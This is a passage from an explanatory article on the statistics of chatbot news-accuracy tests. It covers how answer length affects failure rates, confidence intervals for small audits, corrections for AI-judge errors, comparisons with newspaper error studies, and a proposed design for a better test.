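### Longer answers have more chances to fail

NewsBench fails an answer if even one of its claims is false, so a chatbot that writes more is more likely to fail. Suppose an answer makes *n* claims, each false with probability *p*, and an error in one claim makes errors in the others no more or less likely. All the claims are then true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the answer contains at least one error with probability

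1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The next table compares this prediction with what Wilde and colleagues observed.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with an error, predicted | Answers with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.86 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |

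The prediction is too high for all four models, probably because errors cluster. A chatbot that relies on Tuesday's report of the invented earthquake will get the numbers of dead, injured and missing wrong in the same answer, while its answers on other subjects may contain no errors. Claude's failed answers contained about 1.8 false claims each, compared with the 1.4 that independent errors would produce.

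Variation in length also lowers the share of failed answers. At Claude's rate of false claims, each of two answers with 17 claims would have a 53% chance of failing. If one had seven claims and the other 27, the total number of claims would be the same, but their average chance of failing would be 48%.

If all four models had written answers as short as Gemini's, the formula would give failure rates of about 40% for Claude, 34% for Grok, 30% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5.5. Length therefore explains more than half of the predicted gap between Claude and Gemini, but very little of GPT-5.5's lead. A one-claim answer from Claude would fail 4.3% of the time, about as often as the best model in the Stanford test, which asked for single facts. The models and questions differ, so the match is partly luck, but it shows that error rates of 4% and 41% can come from equally reliable writing.

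The same formula predicts that 78% of Google's AI Overviews would contain an unsupported claim, based on 13 claims each and an 11% chance of failure per claim. Xu and colleagues found 58%. Unsupported claims probably cluster more here because one page that the researchers couldn't read, such as a YouTube video, could leave several claims in the same overview without support.

NPR's journalists checked the gist and central facts of each answer rather than every sentence, so a long answer had few extra chances to fail.

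### Small samples and shared claims

Claude repeated false claims in response to three of NewsGuard's 30 prompts in August 2025, which is 10%. A different set of 30 prompts could easily have produced one false answer or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

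Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96. For three failures in 30, the interval runs from about 3% to 26%. For Gemini's five failures, which The Decoder reports as 16.67%, it runs from 7% to 34%. Thirty prompts are far too few to justify reporting the rate to two decimal places.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes 30 unrelated prompts, but NewsGuard writes three about each of ten claims. A chatbot that repeats a hoax when asked neutrally will probably also repeat it when the question assumes it is true. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per claim and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same claim. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 prompts carry as much information as 15 unrelated ones, and Claude's interval widens to 2–34%. If the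 three results on each claim were always the same, Claude's result would be equivalent to one failure in ten, with an interval of 2–40%.

Combining all the chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because they are all tested on the same ten claims. In the eleven audits from July 2024 to August 2025, the monthly rate typically differed from its average by about seven percentage points (the standard deviation). If the 300 answers in each audit were unrelated, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points. Most of the extra variation probably comes from the choice of claims. Five of the 55 pairs of audits in that period differ by at least 17 points, the size of the well-known rise from 18% to 35%.

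The Stanford test is far more precise. With 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate of 4.4% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The true margin is slightly wider, because Suzgun and colleagues drew the 25 daily questions for each service from only 15 articles, so some questions shared a story. The overlap seems to have mattered little, since GPT-5's daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is what chance alone would produce with 150 questions a day.

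### Mistakes by the graders

A larger sample doesn't help if the grader makes the same kind of mistake throughout. Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of the wrong answers and also rejects a share *f* of the right ones. If the true error rate is *r*, the judge will report a rate of

*q* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the corrected rate:

*r* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge that catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones flags 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones. It therefore reports an error rate of 12.5%. The formula recovers the true rate: (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 0.10, or 10%.

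The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate *f*. If the judge rejected 8% of right answers, the same 12.5% would imply a true error rate of about 6%. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. With only ten wrong answers in 1,000, the judge in the example would flag about 58 answers, 50 of them right. As chatbots improve, most of the answers flagged by a judge that was good enough for older models may be false alarms.

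The formula doesn't work for NewsBench. It would give every model a negative corrected error rate, because the judge's false-alarm rate in the trial was higher than the share of claims it rejected for any model in the main test. To use the formula, Forum AI would need to measure false alarms on claims drawn at random from ordinary answers.

High agreement among graders doesn't rule out grading errors. Suzgun and colleagues put the uncertainty from disagreements between their three AI judges at two or three points, but that figure doesn't include any mistakes all three judges made. Nobody can calculate a correction for the EBU review, because the EBU did not have a second set of journalists mark the same answers.

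### What the tests ask and what they count

How a study defines failure can change its result more than which chatbot it tests. The EBU's journalists marked 2,709 answers, and the same marks produce several very different failure rates, depending on the definition used.

| What counts as failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones | 48% |
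| A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| A significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |

Suppose a chatbot gives the right death toll for the earthquake, adds Tuesday's outdated injury count and provides no link. The answer would count as correct on a Stanford-format question about the death toll. NewsBench would fail it because of the injury count. The EBU would fail it for the missing link, even if both numbers were right, and the answer's citation recall under Liu and colleagues' definition would be zero.

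The choice of questions has a similarly large effect. In the EBU review, the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% to 48%, depending on the question. A test using only the easiest or only the hardest kind of question could have produced either figure. NewsGuard and NPR asked only about falsehoods, and the Tow Center asked chatbots to identify where a passage came from, a task few people need a chatbot for.

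No formula can convert the results of one kind of test into those of another, so averaging the rates in the first table would be meaningless. Adjusting NewsBench's results for length makes its four models easier to compare with each other, but doesn't predict how often they would repeat a Russian hoax.

### Missing questions, degrees of error and repetition

None of these tests uses a random sample of the news questions people ask chatbots. The EBU took its questions from what audiences had typed into search engines, and NewsBench took almost half of its prompts from forums and social media. Both sources are better than questions invented by a researcher, but people may write differently to a chatbot. People also continue the conversation after the first reply, while the EBU's broadcasters started a new chat for every question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of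 Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves the answer. A test that stops after the first reply can't measure how much the answer would improve, or how often a second reply would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The tests also do little to measure how serious an error is. The EBU separated minor issues from significant ones, but a wrong date in a story about astronauts and wrong advice about medicine could both count as significant. NewsBench and the Stanford test have only two grades. A useful scale would account for how far the answer is from the truth and what a reader might do because of it. For example, a share price that is wrong by a few dollars matters little to someone following the news but more to someone about to sell.

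Most of the tests also record only one answer per question from each chatbot. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, it may always fail on the same fifth of questions, or it may fail on any question one time in five. A single round of testing would produce the same score in both cases, but asking again would help a user only in the second.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is one of the few tests designed to tell these cases apart. The British charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers on five criteria, including consistency. For the first phase, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or applied a rule from one part of the United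 Kingdom to the whole country, and one model stopped answering coherently.

The results can't give an overall error rate for news because they come from 22 questions, mostly about civic matters in Britain. Repeating a question many times measures that question more precisely, but doesn't make up for having few questions. NewsGuard notes that a user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations can change a chatbot's answers, so repeating questions from a single account would still miss some of the variation.

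### How often newspapers make mistakes

An error rate for chatbots is hard to judge without knowing how often people get the same things wrong. The closest figures for people come from studies of newspapers. In 1936 the researcher Mitchell Charnley sent 1,000 articles from three local papers to people cited in them and asked them to look for errors, which they found in 46% of the articles.

Scott Maier, an American journalism researcher, used much the same method in the largest such study, which covered 14 American newspapers. He sent out 4,800 articles and received 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares his results with those from the two countries. Respondents found factual errors in 48% of the American stories and, in a similar survey, in 60% of stories from five Swiss newspapers. The Italian figure was 52%, but only 15% of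 those contacted replied. Counting "subjective" errors, such as a missing fact or a quotation taken out of context, raises the American figure to 61%, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

Most of the errors were small. American sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The most common errors were misquotations, in 21% of stories, followed by inaccurate headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). In an Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues cite, only 3.4% of 134 respondents rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious.

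Newspapers rarely corrected the mistakes. According to Slate, sources in another of Maier's studies reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers published corrections for 23 of the stories, less than 2%. Uncorrected stories stay online, where chatbots can find them.

Newspaper errors also cluster in some stories. Maier's sources found an average of 1.36 errors per story, according to figures reproduced by Stray. If the errors had been spread at random, about 74% of stories would have contained at least one, but only 61% did.

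The American rate of 48% equals the share of chatbot answers in which the EBU's journalists found any factual inaccuracy, but the two studies identified errors differently, so the match doesn't show that chatbots and newspapers are equally accurate. Maier relied on people with first-hand knowledge of the story, who could recognise a wrong job title or a quotation they had never given. The EBU's journalists had to check answers against published sources and would have missed many errors of that kind. The people in a story may also call something an error because they dislike how it portrays them.

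Disagreements of this kind can be very large. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) went back to the reporters at two newspapers in San Jose, California, with 270 articles that sources had reviewed. The sources had found errors in 47% of the articles. They had reported 200 errors outside the headlines, and the reporters disputed 78% of them. The reporters accepted 46% of claims about names, numbers and other facts, but only 5% of claims about omissions, misquotations or emphasis. Tillinghast concludes that even by the reporters' account, two stories in ten contain a mistake. His figures imply slightly fewer, since the reporters admitted about 44 errors, which can affect at most 16% of 270 stories. The true rate presumably lies between the reporters' figure and the sources'.

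Length also affects newspapers' error rates. Sources in San Jose found errors in 40% of articles shorter than ten column inches and 63% of those longer than 20. If errors are independent and a short article has a 40% chance of containing one, an article twice as long has a 64% chance. Any comparison with chatbots would have to allow for length, since a newspaper story may contain many more facts than an answer about who the Pope is.

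The tasks differ too. Reporters have to find out what happened, often before anyone else has published it, while chatbots mostly repeat facts that reporters have already gathered. A chatbot therefore adds its own errors to the newspaper's. Maier's main study is also from 2005, and newsrooms have changed a great deal since.

Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot should ideally be able to compare it with their own ability to find the answer using a search engine. NPR's comparison with search results came close, but didn't show which link a person would open or believe. Caulfield said that if students with a search engine got three-quarters of such questions right, a teacher "would be ecstatic". He was guessing from his experience as a teacher, and nobody has yet tested people on the same questions.

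### A better test

A better test would start with a random sample of questions people have asked chatbots about the news. Developers have millions of these. Outside researchers could ask volunteers to donate their conversations, as Amani and colleagues did, although people willing to share their chats may not be typical users. The researchers would include the earlier part of the conversation with any follow-up question. With 1,000 questions, each about a different story, an error rate of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8–12%.

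The researchers could keep half of the questions from month to month, updating the correct answers on each test date, and replace the other half. The questions they kept would show whether a chatbot had improved, while the new ones would show how it handled the latest news and would be harder for developers to train for. The researchers would use the ordinary apps from the countries where people had asked the questions, repeat each question on several days, and save every answer along with the pages it cited.

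Each answer would receive several separate marks:

- whether it got the main point right, got it wrong or declined to answer;
- how many claims it made and how many were false;
- how serious each false claim was;
- whether the cited pages supported the claims.

Readers could then see error rates per claim and per answer, and a missing link would no longer count the same as a wrong death toll.

An AI judge could mark all the answers if experts checked enough of its work, including answers it had passed. Suppose it flags 100 answers out of 1,000. Experts review all 100 and confirm that 70 are wrong. They also review 200 of the 900 that passed and find that six (3%) are wrong, which suggests about 27 errors among the 900. The estimated total is then 97 wrong answers, or 9.7%. This method doesn't require the judge to be equally accurate on every kind of answer, and it avoids the impossible results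 that the correction formula gives for NewsBench. But for a precise estimate, experts would have to review more than 200 passed answers for each chatbot.

The work would be substantial but manageable. In the EBU review, 271 journalists marked 3,062 answers, about 11 each. At that rate, reviewing 300 answers a month would take 27 journalists. Two of them would need to mark some of the same answers independently so that the researchers could publish how closely the two agreed.

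For the human comparison, volunteers would answer a few hundred of the same questions on the same day. They would have ten minutes for each and could use a search engine with its AI summaries turned off. Graders would not be told whether a person or a chatbot had made each claim, and they would see claims individually because the style of a full answer would often reveal its source. They could also grade claims from newspaper stories about the same events this way, which would give the first direct comparison between chatbots' errors and journalists'.

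Some questions would still have no agreed answer, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. Reviewers with different political views could judge whether an answer gave the relevant facts and represented the main positions fairly. The researchers should publish those results separately from the factual error rate.
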